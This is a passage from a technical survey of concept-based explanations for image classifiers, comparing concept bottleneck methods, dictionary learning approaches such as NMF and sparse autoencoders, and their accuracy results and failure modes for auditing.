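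The last filter depends on how the method computes its scores. The backbone can be any network, so phrase vectors from CLIP do not fit its feature space. CLIP therefore acts as a teacher. It scores every training image against every phrase, and the method then fits one direction per concept in the backbone's own feature space, so that the new scores follow CLIP's. Let $p_i$ hold CLIP's scores for concept $i$ across the training images and $q_i$ the new scores, both rescaled to mean zero and variance one. The fit maximises

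$$\mathrm{sim}(p_i,q_i)=\frac{q_i^3\cdot p_i^3}{\lVert q_i^3\rVert_2\,\lVert p_i^3\rVert_2},$$

where the cube applies to each entry. An image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above counts as 1, so the fit concentrates on the images where the concept is strongest. If the similarity on held-out images stays below 0.45, the concept goes.

The model ends in a sparse decision layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The table compares the model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of the original network and of a sparse layer fitted directly to the unnamed features.

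| Dataset | Concepts in the bank | Original | Sparse, unnamed features | Label-Free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| CUB | 211 | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

In 2023 this model was the first concept bottleneck to work at ImageNet's scale. It also beat the sparse layer on unnamed features on three of the five datasets, perhaps because directions that match describable properties separate the classes better than single features do. Its accuracy figures look better partly because it uses 30 concepts per class, which makes for a long explanation. When Srivastava and colleagues cut the same kind of model to five concepts per class, it reached 60.30% accuracy on ImageNet.

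Accuracy is a poor way to detect a bad concept bank. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.56% without any filters, slightly above the 86.26% it reached with all of them. But without the filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain nothing. Accuracy does fall sharply when a bank has almost no relevant concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues got 2.19% on CUB with ConceptNet as the source, because ConceptNet has no useful entry for a name like "Groove billed Ani".

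The list also changes from one run to the next. A second ImageNet bank, with 4,380 concepts, gave nearly the same accuracy, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five lists for CIFAR-100 with a similar procedure. The lists averaged 26.42 concepts per class before filtering and 17.49 after, and they overlapped only moderately in meaning. Two auditors with the same classifier and procedure could therefore start from different vocabularies, which adds to the instability of the lasso.

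### Choosing for distinctiveness and variety

LaBo, introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), generates far more text. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model splits them into short phrases, and a string search removes the class names. A selection rule then keeps $k$ concepts per class, 50 by default, which makes 10,000 for CUB and 50,000 for ImageNet.

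For class $y$ with candidates $S_y$, it looks for the subset $C_y$ that maximises

$$\alpha\sum_{c\in C_y}D(c)\;+\;\beta\sum_{c_1\in S_y}\max_{c_2\in C_y}\cos(c_1,c_2).$$

The first term rewards discriminability. LaBo averages a concept's CLIP score over the training images of each class and divides by the total over all classes, which gives every class a share $p_y$. The concept's discriminability is $D(c)=\sum_y p_y\log p_y$, which is high when a few classes have most of the total. With three classes, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.64, while equal shares give −1.10. The second term rewards coverage, meaning that every candidate should have a similar concept in the chosen set. A new concept adds less coverage once the set contains a similar one. Because of this property, called submodularity, adding the best remaining concept at each step gives a set whose score is within a constant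 factor of the best possible.

LaBo scores the phrases with CLIP and passes its class weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive and makes them add up to one. Since no weight is exactly zero, every concept in the bank contributes to every class, which is why a handful of LaBo's concepts accounts for so little of a logit.

Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, against 51.7% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. With all the training data, LaBo scored 85.7% and the linear classifier 87.4%. GPT-3's descriptions therefore help most when images are scarce. LaBo's selection rule also helped more with fewer images, beating random choice among the candidates by almost four points with one image per class and by less than one point with all the data.

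CLIP matched LaBo's concepts to images less accurately than it matched randomly chosen candidates, a weakness that classification accuracy did not show. Human raters looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept and judged that the concept really applied to 14.1% of them for LaBo and 22.5% for the random candidates. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's selection rule favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. Some of these datasets have very small images that are hard to judge, so the gap is more informative than the absolute figures.

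### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM (2024), by Srivastava and colleagues, replaces CLIP's similarity scores with yes-or-no labels tied to a location in the image. The candidate phrases come from the Label-Free prompts. For each training image, Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a phrase describes, receives the candidates for that image's class and returns boxes with confidence values. A concept counts as present in an image if at least one of its boxes has a confidence above 0.15. VLG-CBM removes a concept from the bank if it is not present in any training image.

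A linear concept layer then learns to predict these labels from the frozen backbone's features. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no prediction, with extra weight to offset the rarity of positive labels. Some training images are crops around a single box, labelled only with that box's concept. The crops made little difference on CUB, where accuracy was 75.83% with the best setting and 75.73% without crops. A sparse layer makes the final prediction from the concept scores.

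With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM reached 75.79% on CUB and 73.15% on ImageNet, compared with 53.51% and 60.30% for Label-Free CBM on the same backbones. Some of this large gain may come from class information that enters the concept scores, because the detector receives only the phrases listed for the image's own class. A concept from another class's list is therefore labeled absent even when it is plainly visible. If two species have red bills but "red bill" is listed for only one, the concept layer is trained to mark it present for that species and absent for the other, so it learns to distinguish the species rather than to detect red bills.

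The methods also differ in the size and wording of their banks, which makes their published accuracies hard to compare. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave all of them the same 112 expert concepts for CUB. They measured class predictions with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. An ordinary concept bottleneck with human labels scored 0.69, Label-Free CBM 0.68, VLG-CBM 0.60 and LaBo 0.27, though LaBo was the only one without a backbone trained on birds. VLG-CBM's lead over Label-Free CBM disappeared, and the scores were lower than the accuracies in the original papers. Debole and colleagues suspect that the larger original banks pass on more information about the class, whether or not the concepts are meaningful.

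### What a bank gets wrong or leaves out

Language models sometimes describe classes with facts that a photograph can't show. Label-Free CBM's banks included "loud music". LaBo's top three concepts by weight for the Arctic tern included "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and its top three for the Barberton daisy included a scientific name for the dandelion. Raters judged 4.8% of LaBo's top concepts non-visual and 8.0% nonsensical. A vision-language model still gives such phrases a score. "Loud music" probably scores high on photographs of nightclubs, so its score would reflect the type of place.

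VLG-CBM's detector should remove phrases like this, since there is nothing to draw a box around. But the filter is weak, because one mistaken box with a confidence above 0.15 anywhere in the training set is enough to keep the concept.

Filters can also remove good concepts. Label-Free CBM, for example, deleted "legs" and "a wheel" from its CIFAR-10 list, although the dataset has many images of horses, deer, cars and trucks. CLIP gives low scores on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the presence filter partly measures what CLIP can detect at that resolution. The learnability filter removes a concept when the backbone's features cannot reproduce CLIP's scores, which can happen because the backbone does not represent the concept or because CLIP's scores are poor. An auditor who finds "a wheel" missing from an explanation cannot tell which of these causes applies, or whether the classifier ignores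 wheels.

Some useful properties are missing from the list. Oikarinen and colleagues show a photograph of a barn spider that their ImageNet model classified as a European garden spider, and they attribute the error to the lack of any concept that separates the two. Fine patterns of this kind are hard to put into words. For an audit, the more serious omissions are cues that nobody would think to name. A language model asked how to recognise melanoma is unlikely to mention a photographic artefact that happens to accompany malignant lesions in one hospital's images. If the classifier relies on the artefact, the explanation will attribute the artefact's effect to whichever listed concepts correlate with it.

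### The residual branch

Yuksekgonul and colleagues dealt with missing concepts by adding a second path around the bottleneck. They first fit the concept layer $g$ and fix it. Then they fit a linear layer $r$ that reads the raw feature vector $h$, and they add the two outputs:

$$\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(s(x))+r(h),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $s(x)$ holds the concept scores, $y$ is the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. The result is the hybrid version, PCBM-h. With the image-based bank it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 77.7% to 87.1%, and on the second skin dataset it closed most of the gap, from 0.736 to 0.801.

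With the residual added, the concept contributions no longer add up to the logit. In the bird example, the contributions of 2.40, 0.80 and −0.15 sum to 3.05. If the residual adds −1.60, the logit is 1.45, and the largest contribution against the species is not tied to any named concept. The concept weights are identical with and without the residual, so a chart of them looks the same whether the residual is negligible or changes the decision. *Concept Cones* describes this trade-off as keeping the original performance "at the cost of reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck constraint".

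Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the residual does little harm, because it mostly changes predictions when the concept model is unsure and wrong. That is reassuring on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the residual raises accuracy by 16 points, so it must change at least 16 of every 100 predictions.

Their own editing experiments give a more direct measure. In ten tasks, one class appeared in training with a misleading object, such as a dog in every photograph of a table, that was missing or different in the test images. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero for "table" and rescaling the remaining weights raised average accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 75.0% in the plain concept model. In the hybrid, accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 71.3%, since the residual could still use the dog. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the two versions gained about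 the same, 9.9 and 9.4 points. That experiment used the richer text-based concepts, which may have left less for the residual to add. Switching off the residual and measuring the drop in accuracy is a reasonable first check on any hybrid model.

### Banks since 2025

Much of the recent work follows the Label-Free recipe with different components. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to write separate concept lists for broad and narrow classes, then applies filters from the 2023 paper. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the recipe to chest X-rays, where ordinary CLIP is weak. It gets candidate concepts from GPT-4o and filters them with a version of CLIP trained on medical images. Its filtering rules are similar, with a length limit of 50 characters, a similarity limit of 0.9, and a presence cutoff of 0.2 applied to each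 concept's single best-matching image.

Other papers take the words from different sources. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that a language model invents some concepts and misses others, so it first gathers descriptions of each class from specialist websites and reference sources. This should prevent mistakes like the dandelion's name, but it does not help with cues that no reference work describes.

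*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes an entropy-based score for the whole bank, where lower is better. In its test on 100 ImageNet classes, the score depended heavily on the vision-language model used. With SAIL, a relevant list scored 3.660 and a list of Roman-law terms scored 4.504, but with CLIP the two scored 4.479 and 4.480. With FLAIR, the Roman-law list scored slightly better. The paper also mixed random words into the CUB attributes and found that deleting concepts by this score lowered the entropy faster than deleting them at random, which is close to guaranteed because the score is the entropy.

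Two other methods judge concepts by what the model loses without them. *ReCBM* (2026) ranks concepts by their effect on the prediction and searches for a compact set that keeps both class accuracy and concept accuracy at the full model's level. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a small set and adds to it. In each round it finds the inputs where the concept model disagrees most with the original classifier, then adds concepts for the parts of those inputs that the classifier uses and the current set misses. An automated agent names the concepts afterwards and tests the names by intervening on the images or text. This criterion is better for explaining an existing classifier than Label-Free CBM's filters or LaBo's selection rule, neither of which uses the original classifier's predictions.

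## Concepts found in the classifier's own features

An external concept bank cannot contain a cue that nobody thought to list. Discovery methods can find such cues because they search the classifier's own features for patterns that recur across many images. Each pattern is a candidate concept, which is named after it is found. For example, the search could find a photographic artefact in one hospital's images, provided the features encode it and the search separates it from other patterns.

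### Clusters of image patches

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which explains one class at a time. ACE takes about 50 images of the class and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The smallest segments capture textures and colours, while the larger ones capture parts and whole objects. ACE enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It then applies k-means clustering, which divides the segments into a preset number of groups by how close their activations are to each group's average. ACE discards segments that lie far from the centre of their group and ranks the remaining groups, its concepts, by TCAV score.

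Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected for that class. They also pasted each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, so for those classes it hardly needed the parts to be arranged correctly.

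Thirty participants could tell which of six segments did not belong in 99% of questions, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They were less consistent when describing a concept in one word, with 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym of it.

ACE has two weaknesses when used to explain single decisions. First, a segment either belongs to a group or does not, so concepts have no graded scores and their contributions cannot add up to a logit. Second, ACE discards outliers, which removes rare cues. If grass appears in only one photograph of a police van, ACE drops it, which is sensible for summarizing the class but unhelpful for explaining why the network misclassified that photograph.

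### Factorising the features

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced clustering with nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF). Their method, ICE, uses the fact that a convolutional network computes a feature vector for each region of an image and averages these vectors before the decision layer. Let $A$ be a table with one row per region and one column per feature. NMF looks for a table of concept scores $S$ and a table of concept directions $D$ that minimise

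$$\lVert A - SD\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad S\ge 0,\; D\ge 0 .$$

The expression sums the squared differences between the original features and their reconstruction. Each row of $D$ is one direction, and because $D$ has far fewer rows than $A$, the method cannot copy the features and has to find directions that many regions share. The two constraints let concepts only add to one another, so a region becomes a sum of parts. These constraints suit networks whose features are never negative, as in most convolutional networks.

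Suppose a network has three features, and NMF finds a bill direction (2, 1, 0) and a wing direction (0, 1, 3). A region that shows only a bill has a bill score of 1 and a wing score of 0. An image with both has a score of 1 for each, so its reconstructed feature vector is the sum of the two directions, (2, 2, 3).

Clustering is a restricted case of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) in which each region has one score of 1 and the rest are 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) is less restricted, because its directions may have negative entries. Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods by feeding the reconstructed features back into the network. PCA reproduced the original predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering was worst. With at least 30 concepts, accuracy fell by 2 to 5% under NMF and PCA. The test was somewhat easy because it considered only the top five classes as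 candidates.

They also asked 157 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts, each shown through example images. Random guessing would give an average accuracy of 20%, and they excluded anyone who scored below that from the analysis.

| Network and dataset | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
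| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, people were as confident with PCA's concepts as with NMF's, but they were right half as often with PCA's.

CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), applies NMF to random crops of images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the assignment is correct. An audit that used only correctly classified images would miss the failures. To score a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and finds the nonnegative scores that best reconstruct the image's features. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling snow.

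When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. People who were shown a crop alongside groups of crops for a sub-concept and its parent preferred the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

CRAFT ranks concepts with the total Sobol index. It multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, recomputes the logit many times, and measures how much of the logit's variance involves each concept. When the features come from the layer just before the decision layer, the logit is a sum of concept contributions $c_j$. Each random multiplier then adds a variance of $c_j^2/12$, so the index of concept $j$ is $c_j^2/\sum_i c_i^2$. For a bird photograph with contributions of 2.40, 0.80 and −0.15, the indices are 90%, 10% and 0.4%, whereas the shares of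 total absolute contribution are 72%, 24% and 4%. The index therefore exaggerates the leading concept, and it doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class. It is more useful at earlier layers, where concepts interact.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. They scored each method relative to people who saw no explanation, so a score of 1 means no benefit. On telling huskies from wolves, where the network had a known bias, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best heatmap method 1.34 and ACE 1.15. On telling two fox species apart, CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78, so neither helped.

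### Sparse autoencoders

NMF finds at most a few dozen directions, usually for one class. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may represent many more concepts than it has features by giving them overlapping directions and activating only a few at a time. To handle this case, a sparse autoencoder learns one large set of directions for all classes and uses only a few of them for each image.

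Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), from De Santis and colleagues, uses a standard version. An encoder computes the concept scores from the feature vector $h$, and a decoder rebuilds the features:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(h-b_0)+e\big),\qquad \hat h = \sum_j s_j d_j + b_0 .$$

Here $E$ is a matrix of learned weights, $e$ and $b_0$ are learned offsets, and $d_j$ is the direction of concept $j$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is how a concept becomes exactly absent. Training minimises the average over all images of

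$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j s_j .$$

The first term keeps the information in the features. The second penalises concept scores in proportion to their size, so the autoencoder uses a direction only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with more directions than features could copy its input and learn nothing interpretable. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero scores, as the lasso shrinks weights. For a single direction of length one, the best score is the unpenalised score minus $\lambda/2$. Some newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping the $K$ largest scores and setting the rest to zero.

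Training an autoencoder requires no labels. Unlike CRAFT, the trained autoencoder scores a new image in one pass and can handle features with negative values, such as CLIP's.

A good autoencoder should preserve what the decision layer needs. De Santis and colleagues measured this as recovered loss,

$$1-\frac{L(\hat h)-L(h)}{L(0)-L(h)},$$

where $L$ is the original classifier's loss on the original features, on the reconstructed ones, or on zeros. A value of 100% means that the reconstruction is as good as the original, and 0% that it is no better than feeding in zeros.

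| Dataset | Features | Directions learned | Average active per image | Recovered loss | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 512 | 512 | 7.7 | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| Skin lesions | 2,048 | 512 | 17.1 | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 8,192 | 39.2 | 97.7% | 96.7% |

Only the ImageNet autoencoder has more directions than features. On CUB, reconstruction preserves almost all of the accuracy but only nine-tenths of the loss, so it changes the logits more than the predicted class.

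### Reading weights off the existing decision layer

A dictionary, meaning a set of concept directions, can explain a linear decision layer without any refitting. Write the feature vector as its reconstruction plus a remainder $r$:

$$h=\sum_j s_j d_j+b_0+r .$$

Substituting this into the logit of class $k$, $z_k=w_k\cdot h+b_k$, gives

$$z_k=\sum_j s_j\,(w_k\cdot d_j)\;+\;(b_k+w_k\cdot b_0)\;+\;w_k\cdot r .$$

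Each concept's weight is the dot product of its direction with the class weights $w_k$. The middle term is constant for the class. The last term is the part of the logit that no concept explains, and anyone with the model can compute it for every image. Zhang and colleagues derived this decomposition for NMF, where $b_0$ is zero. It still holds after averaging over image regions because averaging is linear.

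The bill direction is again (2, 1, 0) and the wing direction is (0, 1, 3), with class weights (1, −0.5, 0.2) and no bias. A photograph has features (2.3, 1.4, 3.2), which NMF reconstructs as (2, 2, 3), with a score of 1 for each direction.

| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | 1 × (2 − 0.5) | 1.50 |
| Wing | 1 × (−0.5 + 0.6) | 0.10 |
| Remainder (0.3, −0.6, 0.2) | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.04 | 0.64 |
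| **Logit** | | **2.24** |

The remainder accounts for under 3% of the feature vector's squared length but contributes 29% of the logit, because the class weights are sensitive to its direction. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation, although the length of $w_k$ limits how much a remainder of a given size can change the logit.

The alternative to the dot product is to fit a new sparse layer on the concept scores. The dot product measures exactly how the original logit would change if the features moved along the concept's direction, which at this layer is also TCAV's sensitivity. A refitted weight also depends on which concepts occur together in the training images, so a lasso may keep the webbed-feet concept and drop the water concept even when the original layer has a large weight along the water direction. The dot product keeps both concepts, provided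 the dictionary has a separate direction for each.

The dot product makes explanations long because it is almost never exactly zero, so every concept has some weight for every class. An explanation can be short only if few concepts have nonzero scores. With the ImageNet autoencoder above, an average image has 39 active concepts, each contributing to all 1,000 logits. Many of these contributions may be small, but a summary of a class could still involve thousands of weights. A sparse layer refitted to the original logits can give each class five concepts.

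The identity also holds for any directions, including random ones, as long as the remainder is small or included in the sum. An explanation can therefore add up correctly even if its concepts are not meaningful.

### Matching directions to words

If the backbone is CLIP, the directions lie in a space that also contains text. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP features of a large set of captioned web images, without using the captions. They then gave each direction the word with the most similar text embedding:

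$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\;\cos\big(d_j,\,T(v)\big),$$

where $T$ is CLIP's text encoder and $\mathcal V$ holds the 20,000 most common English words. Finally, they trained a sparse linear layer on the concept scores for each task. One dictionary served ImageNet, Places365 and both CIFAR sets, with no need for a new concept list.

Many names fit well. For example, images that scored high on "asleep" showed sleeping animals of different species across four datasets. In a user study, people found the autoencoder's concepts more coherent than CLIP's individual features, and concepts were less coherent when their directions were less similar to their names. Low similarity can therefore serve as a rough warning that a name fits poorly, since every direction gets the nearest word in the list even when none fits.

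Badly named concepts are easy to find. In a comparison by De Santis and colleagues, a Discover-then-Name model misidentified the species of a great grey shrike, and its top five concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". For a melanoma, the top two were "magnesium" and "ted". A single common word cannot express "white wingbars on gray wings", and a dictionary learned on web images may lack directions for fine differences between birds or lesions.

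The naming step also assumes that image directions and text directions coincide. But *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) reports that ordinary autoencoders trained on CLIP's image and text embeddings tend to learn split dictionaries, in which most directions are active only for images or only for texts. An image-only direction is therefore unlikely to be named correctly by comparing it with text embeddings.

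Their remedy is to train the autoencoder on image-caption pairs with a group-sparse penalty. If $s_j$ is the image's score for concept direction $j$ and $t_j$ is the caption's, the penalty is $\sum_j\sqrt{s_j^2+t_j^2}$. Suppose the image has a single nonzero score of 3 and the caption a single nonzero score of 4. The penalty is 5 if both scores are on the same direction and 3 + 4 = 7 if they are on different ones, so training favors using the same directions for an image and its caption. Training also hides the same random subset of directions from both members of a pair, so both are represented with the remaining directions and fewer directions go unused.

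Kaushik and colleagues tested the sparse scores by classifying images without training a classifier, matching each image's scores to those of the class names. On ImageNet, an ordinary autoencoder with 32 active directions reached 30.3% accuracy, and the group-sparse version reached 37.3%. CLIP's original embeddings reached 68.6%, so the sparse scores lose much of what images and texts have in common.

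Their second test applies the identity above. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP features to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, left it unchanged, and multiplied its weights by each concept direction. The group-sparse dictionary gave "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "young blonde" among its top concepts, which points to the known correlation between blonde hair and gender in that dataset. The ordinary dictionary gave "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". This is a single example, and ranking by weight ignores how often a concept is active, but it shows that the same classifier can look sensible or absurd depending on the dictionary used to explain it.

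### Asking a multimodal model for names and labels

M-CBM (De Santis et al., 2026) removes the need for CLIP. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the features of any trained backbone, then deletes directions that are active on very few images, using a cutoff that lowers the recovered loss by no more than about one point.

To name a direction, M-CBM sends GPT-4.1 the ten images on which it is most active, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten on which it is inactive. Half of the inactive images are random and half closely resemble the active ones, which encourages GPT-4.1 to name the detail that distinguishes the two sets. The prompt forbids class names. After merging near-synonyms, M-CBM had 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

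De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis about what the direction represents, so they do not use the autoencoder's scores in the final model. Instead, GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. The direction is strongly active on up to 500 of these images and inactive on an equal number, half of them again chosen because they resemble the active ones. GPT-4.1 sees 25 images at a time in a grid, next to a reference grid of the 25 most active images. They then train a new linear layer to predict the labels from the frozen features, ignoring, for each concept, the images that have no label for it. Finally, GLM-SAGA fits a sparse decision layer to the true class labels.

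Labelling took about two minutes and 0.14 US dollars per concept, or about 370 dollars for ImageNet. Naming cost another 0.02 dollars per concept. The autoencoder helps keep the cost down by picking out the images worth labelling. Running VLG-CBM's object detector over all of ImageNet for every concept would have taken about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

The table gives percentage accuracy at an NCC of 5, where five concepts on average cover 95% of the absolute contribution to a logit.

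| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM with GPT-4.1 | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| M-CBM with an open-source model | 71.40 | 67.33 | 56.76 |
| VLG-CBM, every concept labelled on all images | 69.12 | 64.55 | too costly |
| Label-Free CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |

With GPT-4.1 as the annotator, M-CBM outperforms the other methods in every comparison, though Discover-then-Name needs a CLIP backbone, so it started from different features. With InternVL3.5, an open-source multimodal model, as the annotator, M-CBM's ImageNet accuracy fell by 15 points, to below that of Label-Free CBM. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more of them were merged, leaving only 1,768 concepts. Accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, since M-CBMs that use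 random words as concepts still score far above chance.

De Santis and colleagues compared the concept scores with labels on test images using ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. M-CBM averaged 90.04% on CUB, 80.57% on skin lesions and 88.90% on ImageNet. For the worst tenth of concepts, the averages were 79.05%, 66.98% and 78.36%. VLG-CBM reached 62.03% on CUB and 73.37% on skin lesions. Each model was tested on its own concepts.

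These test labels come from the same kind of model that produced the training labels, which is GPT-4.1 for M-CBM. A high score therefore shows that the layer can reproduce GPT-4.1's judgments on new images, but not that those judgments are right. On CUB, where crowdworkers had labelled the attributes, GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 69.46% of images when shown grids with a reference set, 65.91% when shown grids without one, and 74.00% when shown one image at a time. The crowd labels are noisy, so these figures understate its accuracy by an unknown amount. Labelling one image at a time would raise the cost for ImageNet to $9,250.

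Naming the concepts introduces its own errors. M-CBM produced puzzling skin-tone concepts for ordinary moles, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole created a visual artefact that GPT-4.1 then described. The explanations can still help debug M-CBM. For one lesion, the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" contributed most to a wrong diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, and setting it to zero corrected the prediction.

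The pipeline loses its initial advantage for auditing the original classifier, because the final model scores concepts along new directions fitted to GPT-4.1's labels and drops the original decision layer. The blue-gray nests explain a mistake made by M-CBM, but the original network may have made a different mistake or none.

### Rebuilding the features from phrases

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) presents PCBM-ReD, which trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP features to discover directions. A multimodal model describes the top images for each direction, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate phrases. A second round of scoring removes phrases that don't describe something visible, don't help separate the classes, or describe shortcuts such as the background.

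A greedy search then chooses phrases whose text embeddings together reconstruct the training images' features. At each step it adds the phrase that most reduces the squared error, skipping any that is a linear combination of those already chosen. A sparse coding algorithm approximates each image's feature vector as a weighted sum of a few of these embeddings, and a linear layer learns to classify the reconstructed features. As before, each concept's weight for a class is the dot product of its text embedding with that class's weights.

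PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original features and 85.72% for LaBo. Without any training on labels, it scored 69.73%, about the same as CLIP's 69.69%. Gong and colleagues varied the number of concepts on three datasets, and accuracy levelled off at around 300.

The near-equal accuracy is unsurprising because the method builds its concepts to reconstruct the features, and enough linearly independent phrases can do that exactly, whatever they mean. The filter against shortcuts is a more serious problem for an audit. If the original features encode an artefact of a hospital's photographs, the autoencoder might find it, but the language model would then remove it as a shortcut. The explanation would omit the artefact even though the classifier still relied on it.

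### When the dictionary is wrong

Training an autoencoder can fail in ways that the reconstruction error does not reveal. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network has two true concepts, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an autoencoder has two units, each of which can learn one direction. Suppose the first unit responds to both concepts and the second to neither. The first unit's best decoder direction is (½, ½), halfway between the two concepts, so it reconstructs each with a squared error of ½. Small changes to either the encoder or the decoder do not reduce the total error, so training can stop there. The second unit is dead, meaning that it never activates and so receives no signal to improve.

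Tang and colleagues prove that spurious minima, where training can get stuck, are widespread in an idealised version of the training problem with very sparse concepts. At such a minimum, an auditor would see a unit whose top images show red bills in some cases and striped wings in others, so any single name for it would be wrong half the time.

A common fix for dead units is to restart them in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Tang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 131,072 units on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that restarting dead units lowered the final reconstruction error. M-CBM instead deletes dead and nearly dead units, which saves money on labelling but may remove a rare concept that matters for a few images.

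Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" unit, and another unit comes to represent border collies. The "dog" unit may then stop responding to border collies, since the second unit already accounts for them. The "dog" unit's top images still show dogs, so it keeps its name. A reader who sees a "dog" score of zero for a photograph of a border collie would wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed the dog.

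Even perfect reconstruction does not single out one dictionary. Suppose two images have features (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the class weights are (1, −0.5). Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both reconstruct the images exactly with nonnegative scores. They explain the first image as follows:

| Dictionary | Scores | Concept weights | Contributions | Logit |
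|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Under A, two concepts are relevant to the class, but their effects cancel out. Under B, the only concept present is irrelevant to the class. Fidelity is perfect in both cases, so no test of agreement with the classifier can distinguish them. The autoencoder's penalty can differ, and if all directions have the same length, it is lower for B, which has a smaller total score. The penalty depends on compactness, not on whether a person would recognise the concepts.

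NMF has the same problem. Fel and colleagues note that its solution is generally not unique, and the usual algorithm, which alternates between improving the scores and the directions, finds only a local minimum, so runs from different starting points can give different concepts. Published error margins may not include this variation. For example, M-CBM's ImageNet accuracy varied by ±0.21 points over three random seeds, but all three runs used the same concepts and labels. De Santis and colleagues found no single set of autoencoder settings that worked across their datasets, so the dictionary depends partly on manual choices.

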